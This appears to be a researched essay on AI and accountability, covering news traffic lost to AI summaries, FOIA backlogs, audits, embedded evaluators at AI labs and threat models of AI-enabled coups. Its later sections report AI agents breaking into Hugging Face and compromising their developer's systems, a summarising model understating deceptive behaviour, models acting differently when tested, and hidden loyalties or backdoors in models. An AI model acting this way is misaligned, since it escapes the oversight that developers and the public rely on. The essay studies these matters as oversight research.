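Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit organisation, applies machine learning to satellite data to find fishing boats, including some that don't broadcast their position. Without this technology, no charity could watch the whole ocean. But a bright spot on a radar image doesn't identify the boat or prove that it was fishing illegally, and usually only a government can board the boat or fine its owner.

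### How AI answers reduce clicks

AI also affects the income that pays for reporting. Many news sites rely on search engines to send them readers, who see advertisements and sometimes subscribe. Since May 2024, Google has put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked an ordinary search result on 15% of pages without an AI summary and 8% of pages with one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of pages that had one, so pages with summaries got about 40% fewer clicks overall. But Google shows summaries mostly for questions and long searches, and someone who asks a question may need only a sentence, so part of the gap might have existed without AI.

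Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ruled out that explanation with a randomised experiment. They had 1,065 Americans install a Chrome extension for two weeks, and for some of them it silently removed the summaries. On searches where Google would have shown a summary, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, 38% fewer than the 0.61 made by people who didn't. On other searches the two groups behaved alike. A revised version in June put the drop at 39.8%, according to PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%*.

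The summaries reduced visits to websites without measurably changing clicks on ads, and people were just as satisfied with their searches when the summaries were hidden. The researchers also wrote in ProMarket that visitors who still clicked through from searches with summaries stayed no longer than other visitors, although Google had claimed that summaries send websites better traffic.

Summaries appeared on 42% of searches in the experiment, so the loss of clicks across all searches was smaller. If the other searches produced 0.63 clicks each with or without the extension, the average fell from about 0.62 to 0.53, or 16%. That loss will grow if Google shows summaries more often. Summaries appeared on 18% of searches in Pew's data from a year earlier, though the two samples aren't directly comparable.

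Both studies cover all websites, not just news sites. Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, according to figures that the analytics company Chartbeat gave the Reuters Institute. AI Overviews probably don't explain all of the drop, because Google has largely kept them off searches about hard news. Some people may have asked a chatbot instead of searching. Chatbots send publishers few readers, accounting for under 1% of the page views that come through links on other sites, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026).

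The total audience has held up better. Weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, partly because there was less election news. There is also some evidence that the effect of summaries has stopped growing. Among search terms that trigger them, the share of searches ending without a click fell from over 45% to 38% during 2025, according to AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*.

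Small publishers lost 60% of their search traffic in Chartbeat's data, while large ones lost 22%. A small local newspaper is often the only one that covers its town council.

The losses also fall on pages whose advertising helps pay for investigations. Sites with weather forecasts, television listings and horoscopes are more likely to have suffered from the summaries than sites with hard news. News executives plan to do more original investigations and less of this service journalism, a plan that suits newspapers that rely on subscriptions better than those that rely on advertising.

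### Blocking AI companies or selling to them

A publisher can ask AI companies not to copy its articles by listing their programs in a file on its website. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) found that about 75% of the top publishers had done this by May 2024. Compared with publishers that hadn't yet blocked the programs or never did, those that blocked them lost about 7% of their visits within six weeks. A panel of real households showed a drop of similar size, though with more uncertainty, which suggests that the lost visits weren't just those of the blocked programs. Zhao and Berman think the most likely reason is that chatbots stopped naming the newspapers, so fewer people thought of visiting them.

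Other publishers license their work to AI companies. OpenAI has signed deals with the Guardian and Axios, and Amazon has signed one with the New York Times, which also sued OpenAI in 2023. The terms of these deals are mostly secret. In the Reuters Institute survey, 20% of executives expected substantial income from licensing, 49% expected a minor contribution and 20% expected nothing. Those who expected nothing were mostly from local publishers, public broadcasters or smaller countries.

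Google plans to let publishers keep their articles out of its AI features, starting with a test in Britain. The competition lawyer Tim Cowen objects that this doesn't give them a way to get paid, according to Stronach in *Study*. And if a newspaper opts out alone, Google's AI summary may quote a competitor instead.

A newspaper that depends on licensing income from an AI company such as OpenAI has the same reason to go easy on that company in its coverage as on any large advertiser.

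### More work per reporter, fewer reporters

AI doesn't yet seem to be replacing many journalists directly. Two-thirds of the executives in the Reuters Institute survey said it had not reduced their staff, and 16% said it had reduced their staff slightly. Zhao and Berman found that publishers' advertisements for editorial jobs had not fallen relative to those for other jobs.

The larger threat to journalists' jobs is publishers' lost income. Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*. That period began before ChatGPT and two years before AI Overviews, so AI can't account for all of the decline. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and also blamed lost search traffic.

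A newsroom can therefore produce less even when each reporter produces more. Suppose each reporter finishes two investigations a year and AI can do 30% of the work ten times as fast. By the multiplier formula, each reporter would then finish about 2.7 a year. Suppose also that search brings in 40% of a newspaper's income and that the newspaper cuts reporters in proportion to the income it loses. The traffic losses in the table come from Chartbeat, and the other inputs are invented.

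| For every 10 reporters | Small publisher | Large publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Search traffic lost | 60% | 22% |
| Reporters left | 7.6 | 9.1 |
| Investigations a year before AI | 20 | 20 |
| Investigations a year if AI can do 30% of the work | 21 | 25 |
| Investigations a year if AI can do 20% of the work | 19 | 22 |

The large publisher gains in both cases, while the small one roughly breaks even or loses. The small publisher is also worse off than the table shows, because the table counts only investigations. If one of the departing reporters was the only person who went to planning meetings, the others won't hear about the problems she would have noticed there. AI can summarise a recording of a meeting, but the recording won't include what officials tell reporters in the corridor afterwards.

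### Requests for government records

Reporters and watchdog groups get many of their documents by requesting them. In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. A chatbot can write a request in seconds, and software can send it to a hundred agencies.

In early 2026, a subcommittee of the federal FOIA Advisory Committee surveyed 193 current and recent government records staff. According to its *2024-2026 Volume and Frequency Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* (2026), 46% had received requests they believed AI had generated, and 50% didn't know whether they had. Most of those who had received such requests thought they made up 10% or less of the total. Staff pointed to nearly identical wording, slightly wrong legal citations and the speed at which requests arrived. One person reported 100 within seconds. These signs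 are weak evidence of AI, since people have sent similar requests with form letters for decades and with scripts for years.

At 25 federal agencies, the number of overdue records requests rose by 27% in the 2025 fiscal year, from 255,890 to 324,543, while the number of full-time records staff fell by 16%, according to *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) by OGIS, the office that mediates disputes over records.

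The effects of extra requests and lost staff are hard to separate. The backlog grew by about 69,000 requests, while the Department of Homeland Security alone receives more than a million a year, according to FedScoop. A few percent more requests, or slightly less work by staff, would be enough to cause that growth.

Differences between agencies suggest that staffing has a large effect on backlogs. The Education Department lost 54% of its records staff, and its backlog grew by 84%. The Small Business Administration increased its records staff by half, and its backlog fell by 73%. But the Treasury lost 39% of its staff and its backlog barely changed, so staffing isn't the whole explanation.

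Agencies could use AI to catch up. The Department of Homeland Security expects to introduce more automation, and staff in the survey wanted AI to help them review and black out documents. This would shorten the wait, but reporters also need agencies to release more. MuckRock (2026), a site that helps people file requests, reports that agencies fully granted only 12.1% of the requests they processed in the 2024 fiscal year. An agency that wants to withhold as much as the law allows could use the same software to find more to black out.

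Agencies can also shrink a backlog by closing requests without answering them. According to the National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026), some agencies write to people who have waited years and close their requests unless they clarify them by a short deadline. The Energy Department, which does this most often, announced in August 2025 that it was closing all requests from before a cut-off date. An AI agent that watches a reporter's inbox can answer a letter asking for clarification the same day.

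A few people in charge of records may have another reason to be unsympathetic to requests. Watchdogs have noted that the Trump administration is putting people in charge of records offices that they once helped flood with requests, according to NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Is Dismantling FOIA*.

Some records staff want to ban AI-generated requests, make requesters prove that they are human, or limit how many each person can file. A limit would hurt a reporter who sends the same request to 50 agencies to compare their answers. Proving identity is little trouble for an honest requester, though it might scare off someone who fears the agency.

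The bill that became California's law against fake public comments also stated, as introduced, that AI systems don't count as a "person" under the state's Public Records Act, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1159* (2026). The version sent to the governor still amended that act. A reporter who uses a chatbot to draft a request in her own name is still a person, but an AI agent that files one on its own probably has no right to an answer.

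### Answering, burying and tracing a story

A company or government that dislikes a story can use AI to get its own version to readers first. Pew found that 6% of the links in Google's AI summaries went to government websites, compared with 2% of links in ordinary results. News websites received 5% in both. Many of the government links probably lead to tax forms and health advice, but the summaries could also link more often to an agency's own account of a scandal.

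Companies can also write web pages that chatbots are likely to quote, which marketers call answer engine optimisation. If a newspaper exposes a company but blocks AI companies from reading its site, a chatbot might find the company's reply and miss the article. Blocking protects the newspaper's work from copying, but it can also leave the chatbot's users with only the company's side of the story.

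The Reuters Institute expects a surge in "pink slime" sites, which publish cheap automated articles that can pass for local news. A company could pay for a hundred harmless articles about itself to bury critical ones in searches for its name. Reporters can use AI to sort through such material, but most ordinary readers won't bother.

AI could also help an organisation find out who spoke to a reporter. An old method is to give each suspect a slightly different version of a memo and see which appears in the press. A language model makes this practical even with thousands of suspects. Reporters can protect a source by paraphrasing a document instead of quoting it, or by comparing two people's copies. They can analyse a leak privately by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Governments have stronger ways to find a source, including surveillance of phones.

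## Auditors of companies and of AI developers

Reporters usually see a company's internal records only if somebody leaks them, but a financial auditor can ask the company for them. Listed companies must publish accounts every year, and an outside accounting firm must give an opinion on whether those accounts are fair.

The auditors first work out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong, for example in sales recorded during the last week of the year. They test the company's safeguards, such as a rule that nobody may both approve a payment and send it. Then they compare a selection of entries with invoices, contracts and bank statements, write to banks and customers to confirm large amounts, and sign the opinion.

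### Testing every payment

Auditors check only a sample of a company's entries because there are too many to check by hand. Suppose a company makes a million payments a year and 50 of them are fraudulent. An auditor who checks 200 payments at random has about a 1% chance of picking at least one of the 50. Software can compare all million payments with the orders and contracts behind them. If it flags 10,000 payments as unusual, including all 50 fraudulent ones, an auditor who checks 200 of the flagged payments at random has about a 64% chance of picking at least one fraudulent payment.

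Real auditors do better than random selection because they concentrate on large and risky entries. The software also helps only if fraudulent payments look unusual. If an employee keeps false invoices about the same size as real ones, the false invoices may never appear among the 10,000.

Testing more entries doesn't help much when the evidence is false. In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its reported cash probably didn't exist. The money was supposedly in banks in the Philippines, and the documents confirming it were forged. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's financial statements for years. Software that compared every balance with its supporting document would have found that they matched. AI also makes such documents easier to forge, so auditors may have to rely more on asking banks directly.

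The best-known evidence on AI and audit quality dates from before ChatGPT. Fedyk, Hodson and Khimich, writing in the *Review of Accounting Studies* in 2022, used more than 310,000 résumés to measure how many AI specialists the 36 largest audit firms employed. A one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's recent AI investment was associated with a 5.0% lower likelihood that a client would later have to restate its accounts (correct them after publication). It was also associated with 0.9% lower fees, and with 3.6% fewer accounting staff after three years and 7.1% fewer after four.

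Firms that invest in AI may also be better run in other ways, so the investment may not have caused the whole difference. Restatements are an imperfect measure because a company corrects its accounts only if somebody finds the mistake. Unusually, the study also considered clients' investment in AI. The researchers interviewed 17 partners at the eight largest American audit firms, who thought their own firms' investment mattered much more to audit quality than their clients' did. That would mean AI strengthens auditors more than the companies they audit, but the partners sell audits and were describing a time when few clients could generate a convincing false contract in seconds.

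Newer evidence mostly shows that nobody is measuring how AI affects audit quality. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC, 2025), published its first guidance on AI in audits together with a review of the six largest firms. The review looked at how firms certify a new tool before audit teams may use it, which the FRC thinks directly affects audit quality. It found "no formal monitoring performed by the firms to quantify the audit quality impact", according to Scottish Financial News' *FRC*. The firms mostly tracked how often staff used a tool, to manage software licences.

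A firm could test a tool on old audits in which errors were later found, and count how many it caught. The firm may prefer not to, since a record of what the tool missed could help an investor who sues it. In *AI in audit* (2025), the FRC asks auditors to document their use of AI tools in the file for each audit, but a file on one audit can't show whether audits in general are improving.

### Who pays the auditor

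The company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, and no tool changes that. In a hypothetical case, an audit firm earns $5 million a year from a client it expects to keep for five more years. If the firm objects to the accounts, it has a 30% chance of losing the client, an expected loss of $7.5 million. If it signs, there is a 10% chance that somebody later proves negligence and wins $50 million from it, an expected loss of $5 million, so the firm does better financially by signing.

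AI could raise the chance of proving negligence. If software flagged the suspicious entry and the firm kept the record, the auditors can't claim that their sample happened to miss it. If that doubled the chance to 20%, signing would cost $10 million on average, and objecting would be cheaper. The records that the FRC wants firms to keep may therefore do more to keep auditors honest than the detection itself, provided that an inspector or a court sees them.

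Lawmakers have tried to reduce companies' influence over their auditors. At companies listed in the United States, for instance, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor, rather than the managers who prepared the accounts doing so. But the committee's members are still directors of the company, and the company still pays the auditor's fee.

### What outside evaluators of AI need

Accounting law has long specified which companies need an audit and what an auditor may demand, but AI developers still largely decide whether outsiders examine the safety of their models and what those outsiders may demand.

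An evaluator needs access to the model. METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete, lists 15 model evaluations in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and METR did the other three without any company's involvement. Those three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their weights, so METR did not need permission.

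Testing only the finished model isn't enough, however. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as tests of frontier models that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught incidents like the one in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. That behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models, which nobody can learn by questioning a model. Models can also notice that they are being tested and behave differently.

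Evaluators depend on the developer for training records, unfinished versions of models and conversations with staff, and usually for computing power as well. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it accepts free access and free tokens from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The last requirement is the right to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post that announced the results. In a financial audit, by contrast, nobody at the client may edit the auditor's opinion.

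METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. METR could state publicly that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

### The investigation at OpenAI

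After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to analyse what its agents had done. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked on OpenAI's premises for six days in total, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reproduces the opening of their report. OpenAI limited their work mainly to the events of 7 to 13 July, and they did not examine earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI investigated and responded.

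OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clarify how it had assembled the data and once to supply a fuller set of transcripts. METR thought these extra records greatly strengthened the report (METR, 2026).

Several readers who discussed the report on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, thought the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. The investigators couldn't question the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers' access to the model too. One reader argued that the report couldn't count as independent, because OpenAI could redact it and could decline to invite METR next time. Another replied that it was still much better than having only OpenAI's account.

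Both points seem right. The investigators disclosed what they hadn't seen, and OpenAI redacted nothing else they considered important. But they couldn't choose which week they examined, and whoever chooses the week can keep the worst events out of the report without redacting anything.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same.

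A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gave details. It requires evaluators to be experts and independent, for instance by holding no shares in the company they examine. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees got company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question.

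Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio started on this tier, examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture looks more like an ordinary audit. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies also run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators said in an open letter that anyone embedded in a lab should have no other major commercial ties to it. The same concern arises in accounting when firms sell consulting to the companies they audit.

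METR can turn down a developer's fee because others fund it, but doing so limits how many people it can hire. In CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says that evaluators need a viable business model. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks, to which Anthropic had compared itself, get teams of resident examiners.

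OpenAI's programme followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) compares Goodfire's role to contract work in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

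These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors may talk in depth only with employees OpenAI has approved, though they can ask to speak with others, and that assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

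Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it, for example that a monitor was switched off for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI may withhold data to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the data look bad.

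Employees may also be afraid to talk to assessors. In October OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, and two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes their account and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Whichever account is right, the dismissals give other engineers a reason to tell assessors less.

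| | METR at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, agreed in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3, one of them from Redwood | about 2.5 full-time | 6 |
| Time | 6 days on site | 11 weeks | 4 months |
| Total working time | about 4 weeks on site | about 28 weeks | about 100 weeks, if full-time |
| Scope | mainly one week of agents' activity | how far AI speeds up research | four agreed questions about subversion |
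| Company may redact? | yes | yes | yes |
| Important evidence redacted | none beyond what the report notes | most of it | no report yet |

### What Anthropic kept out of METR's report

The middle column of the table describes the most complete outside study of an AI company so far. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the study began before the September pledge and is separate from the new programme. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

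METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. If the factor of two is right, Anthropic made about 22 weeks of progress, at the earlier pace, during the 11 weeks that METR spent studying it. So AI speeds up Anthropic's work, while the evaluators' interviews and the negotiations over what they may publish take about as long as before.

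METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. McCandlish defended the redactions in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder for others to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster.

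That is a good reason, but a company with something to hide would give the same one. Readers can't tell which is the case, so they have to trust METR. Investors have to trust an accounting opinion in a similar way, since they never see the auditor's working papers. But an audit regulator can inspect those papers, and no regulator does the same for METR's redacted evidence.

The study did show why access matters, because no test of a public model could have revealed the difference in wording between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said the effect of AI on Anthropic's research was "not yet" a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used figures in that version to calculate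 a value of 1.97 for one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Powers that don't need permission

Embedded evaluators can help with two of the four steps in a check, noticing a problem and proving it, but they can't rule on it or punish anyone. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

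The White House accord of September 2026 does not close that gap. The companies that signed it pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

Governments have stronger tools in Europe. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

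In the United States, the FTC has opened an investigation of the AI industry, and California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested his allegations yet, but the lawsuit lets California ask a judge to order the release of internal messages, including Slack conversations that embedded assessors are not allowed to read.

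| | Can demand records? | Can punish? |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, and access to the model | Yes, with fines |
| FTC investigation | Yes | Only through a later case or settlement |
| California's lawsuit | Yes, if the judge agrees | Yes, if the state wins |
| White House accord | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Only what their contract allows | No |

Bodies with legal power, such as regulators, learn about problems later than embedded evaluators do and have fewer people who understand how frontier models are trained. A regulator would therefore gain most from being able to read the evaluators' unredacted reports.

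Two California bills from 2025 would have regulated the evaluators. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken reports of misconduct. SB 813's approach risks repeating the weakness in accounting, because a strict certifier will lose customers if developers can choose among several and a certificate helps them in court. AB 1405 would at least have created a record of auditors who had misbehaved.

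### Examining a company with its own product

METR and Redwood used AI because three people can't read the transcripts of hundreds of AI agents in six days. LessWrong readers noted from the full report that the analysis used tokens worth about $400,000 at list prices, and that OpenAI supplied them for free. The investigators relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident.

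The investigators caught AI making at least one serious mistake. An agent that summarised a transcript failed to spell out that the behaviour it described was malicious and deceptive. A second agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR found no evidence that either agent did this on purpose. The investigators noticed the mistake because they checked that case themselves, but they couldn't check every transcript.

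A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain serious misconduct and the first model overlooks 100 of them. If a model from another developer also overlooks one in ten, and its errors are independent of the first model's, both will miss about 10 cases. A model from the same developer may miss many of the same cases as the first. If it overlooks 80 of the 100, the second reading catches only 20 more. LessWrong readers asked whether METR could have used Claude or an open-weight model. Neither would have needed to be the best model available, since reading a transcript is easier than carrying out the attack.

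Using a competitor's model introduces a different bias, or at least the appearance of one, because an AI company gains when its rival looks dangerous. Investigators can avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own hardware, as reporters can with leaked documents. But many of the strongest open-weight models of 2026 come from Chinese companies, and an American agency may have rules against using them. An agency investigating the whole industry, as the FTC is, has hardly any American suppliers that it isn't investigating.

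The dependence will soon extend to ordinary audits. Anthropic is preparing to sell its shares on the stock market, and once it does, an accounting firm will have to audit its accounts every year. The firm will probably test Anthropic's payments with software built on a model from Anthropic or one of its competitors, and Anthropic may not want a competitor's model to process its financial records.

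## Governments and the officials they depend on

An outside evaluator needs an AI company's permission to enter, but a government's employees already work inside it and can obstruct it as well as report what they see. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, a clerk can delay paperwork, and a tax collector can leak a file. No law gives them the job of checking the government, but the government needs them for almost everything, so it can do only what enough of them are willing to do.

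In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals turned the dismissal into a national scandal, and the government appointed a new prosecutor within two weeks. Nixon resigned the following August.

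Officials can also refuse for bad reasons. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, stopped issuing marriage licences because the Supreme Court had ruled that same-sex couples could marry. A judge jailed her for five days for refusing to do a task that software would have carried out.

### The argument that AI could remove this check

Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, an essay for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that large undertakings have always needed large workforces, and that somebody had to convince those people that the goal was at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. If AI did the work, a small group could act without convincing anybody. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, apply this to the seizure of a state. Their argument has four premises:

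1. Rulers depend on the cooperation of many people.
2. AI will be able to do those people's work.
3. Governments will give AI the work.
4. The AI will obey whoever is in charge.

History supports the claim that rulers need cooperation, although they may need only a few active helpers. Hadshar mentions a 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, in which 60 troops deposed the president, and one in Ghana in 1981 that took ten soldiers. Such plots can succeed when thousands of other soldiers don't resist, perhaps because they fear bloodshed or don't know who is winning. If the army consisted of obedient machines, a plotter would not have to worry about this resistance.

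AI can't yet replace soldiers and officials. Davidson and colleagues say their scenarios require AI abilities far beyond those of 2025, when they wrote. They cite an estimate that the largest AI company will have computing power of about 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17, so if AI used computing power as efficiently as a brain, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalent workers. The assumption about efficiency may be wrong.

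Replacing soldiers would also require robots. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But no robot can yet do everything a soldier does. Hadshar refers to a survey of AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. Either the researchers expect people to keep many jobs long after machines could do them, or their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

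*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why governments might still replace people with AI. A state that relies on people for its defence may fall behind one that doesn't, and software may cost less than officials. Software that its owners control also doesn't take bribes, build its own power base or object on principle, which makes it most attractive to the rulers who most need a check.

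AI might obey a ruler's illegal orders even if nobody had planned a coup. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that hurriedly buys military robots during a crisis. The supplier trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots carry out illegal orders.

A ruler who relies on AI might not control it. The head of an AI company could have the company's AI workforce build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later generations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that attackers could take over an automated army by hacking it or by using instructions that insiders had hidden in it. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, but so far the deception has been basic and easy to detect.

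### How many people have to refuse

Long before AI can do all of officials' work, it can weaken their ability to limit a government by refusing to take part. Suppose a government wants to round up a minority, and the operation takes the full-time work of 10,000 officials. If 20% of them refuse and the government can't replace them, it can do only 80% of what it planned. But if AI can do 80% of the work almost instantly, the government needs only 2,000 officials and can pick them from the 8,000 who are willing. It falls short only if more than 80% refuse. In this simple model, refusals limit the operation only when the share of officials who refuse exceeds the share of the work that AI can do.

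Leaks also become less likely. The last column assumes that each official involved has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling a reporter, independently of the others.

| Share of the work AI can do | Officials needed | Refusals needed before the operation falls short | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | any | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 5,000 | more than 5,000 | 99% |
| 80% | 2,000 | more than 8,000 | 86% |
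| 95% | 500 | more than 9,500 | 39% |
| 99% | 100 | more than 9,900 | 10% |

The model assumes that any official can do any job. In practice, the last 100 might include the only technicians who can keep the system running, and a few of them could stop the whole operation. But a government can vet, watch and reward 100 people much more easily than 10,000. A $100,000 loyalty bonus for each official would cost $1 billion for the full staff and $10 million for the last 100.

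The work that AI can't do holds regulators back. It also protects people who fear their government, because the government needs someone to agree to do that work.

### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think citizens could lose their influence even if nobody tried to seize power. Governments have had practical reasons to look after their people, who pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. Mass education, for instance, served states that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Governments that rely on oil revenue need less tax from their citizens and tend to answer to them less. The researchers argue that if AI companies came to produce most of a country's output and pay most of its taxes, its government could become similarly independent of its people.

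People may be able to keep political power after losing economic importance if strong institutions already exist. Politicians in democracies court pensioners, who no longer work and can't be drafted, because they vote. Norway has large oil revenues and is one of the world's most democratic countries, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Pensioners' votes count, though, because officials run honest elections and the losers' staff hand over their offices. If AI did that work too, whether votes counted would depend on whoever controlled the AI.

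### Slow adoption, human factories and rival institutions

Governments are slow to adopt technology. The IRS, for example, went back to processing most paper returns by hand. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will replace whole civil services within a few years. Militaries and police may adopt it faster, because they have rivals or threats to respond to and can often buy in secret. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, whom Hadshar cites, gave a 30% chance that by 2030 a G20 country will field a lethal weapon system that works with no human involvement.

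People also still build and maintain the hardware. A government with robot soldiers would need mechanics and workers in chip factories and power stations, and they could strike. This limits a regime that wants to last much more than it limits a coup, which may be over in a day. A strike at a chip factory doesn't switch off the chips already installed, and a foreign supplier may not know how the government is using its product.

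A stronger objection is that rival institutions will also have AI. Hadshar accepts that power may stay spread out by default, because AI self-improvement might stall before any developer gets far ahead and because people who have power now will fight to keep it. She still considers the risk high enough to be very concerning. Much depends on whether rival institutions can act without the officials AI would replace, and on whether police adopt AI faster than the public does.

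### Facial recognition in China

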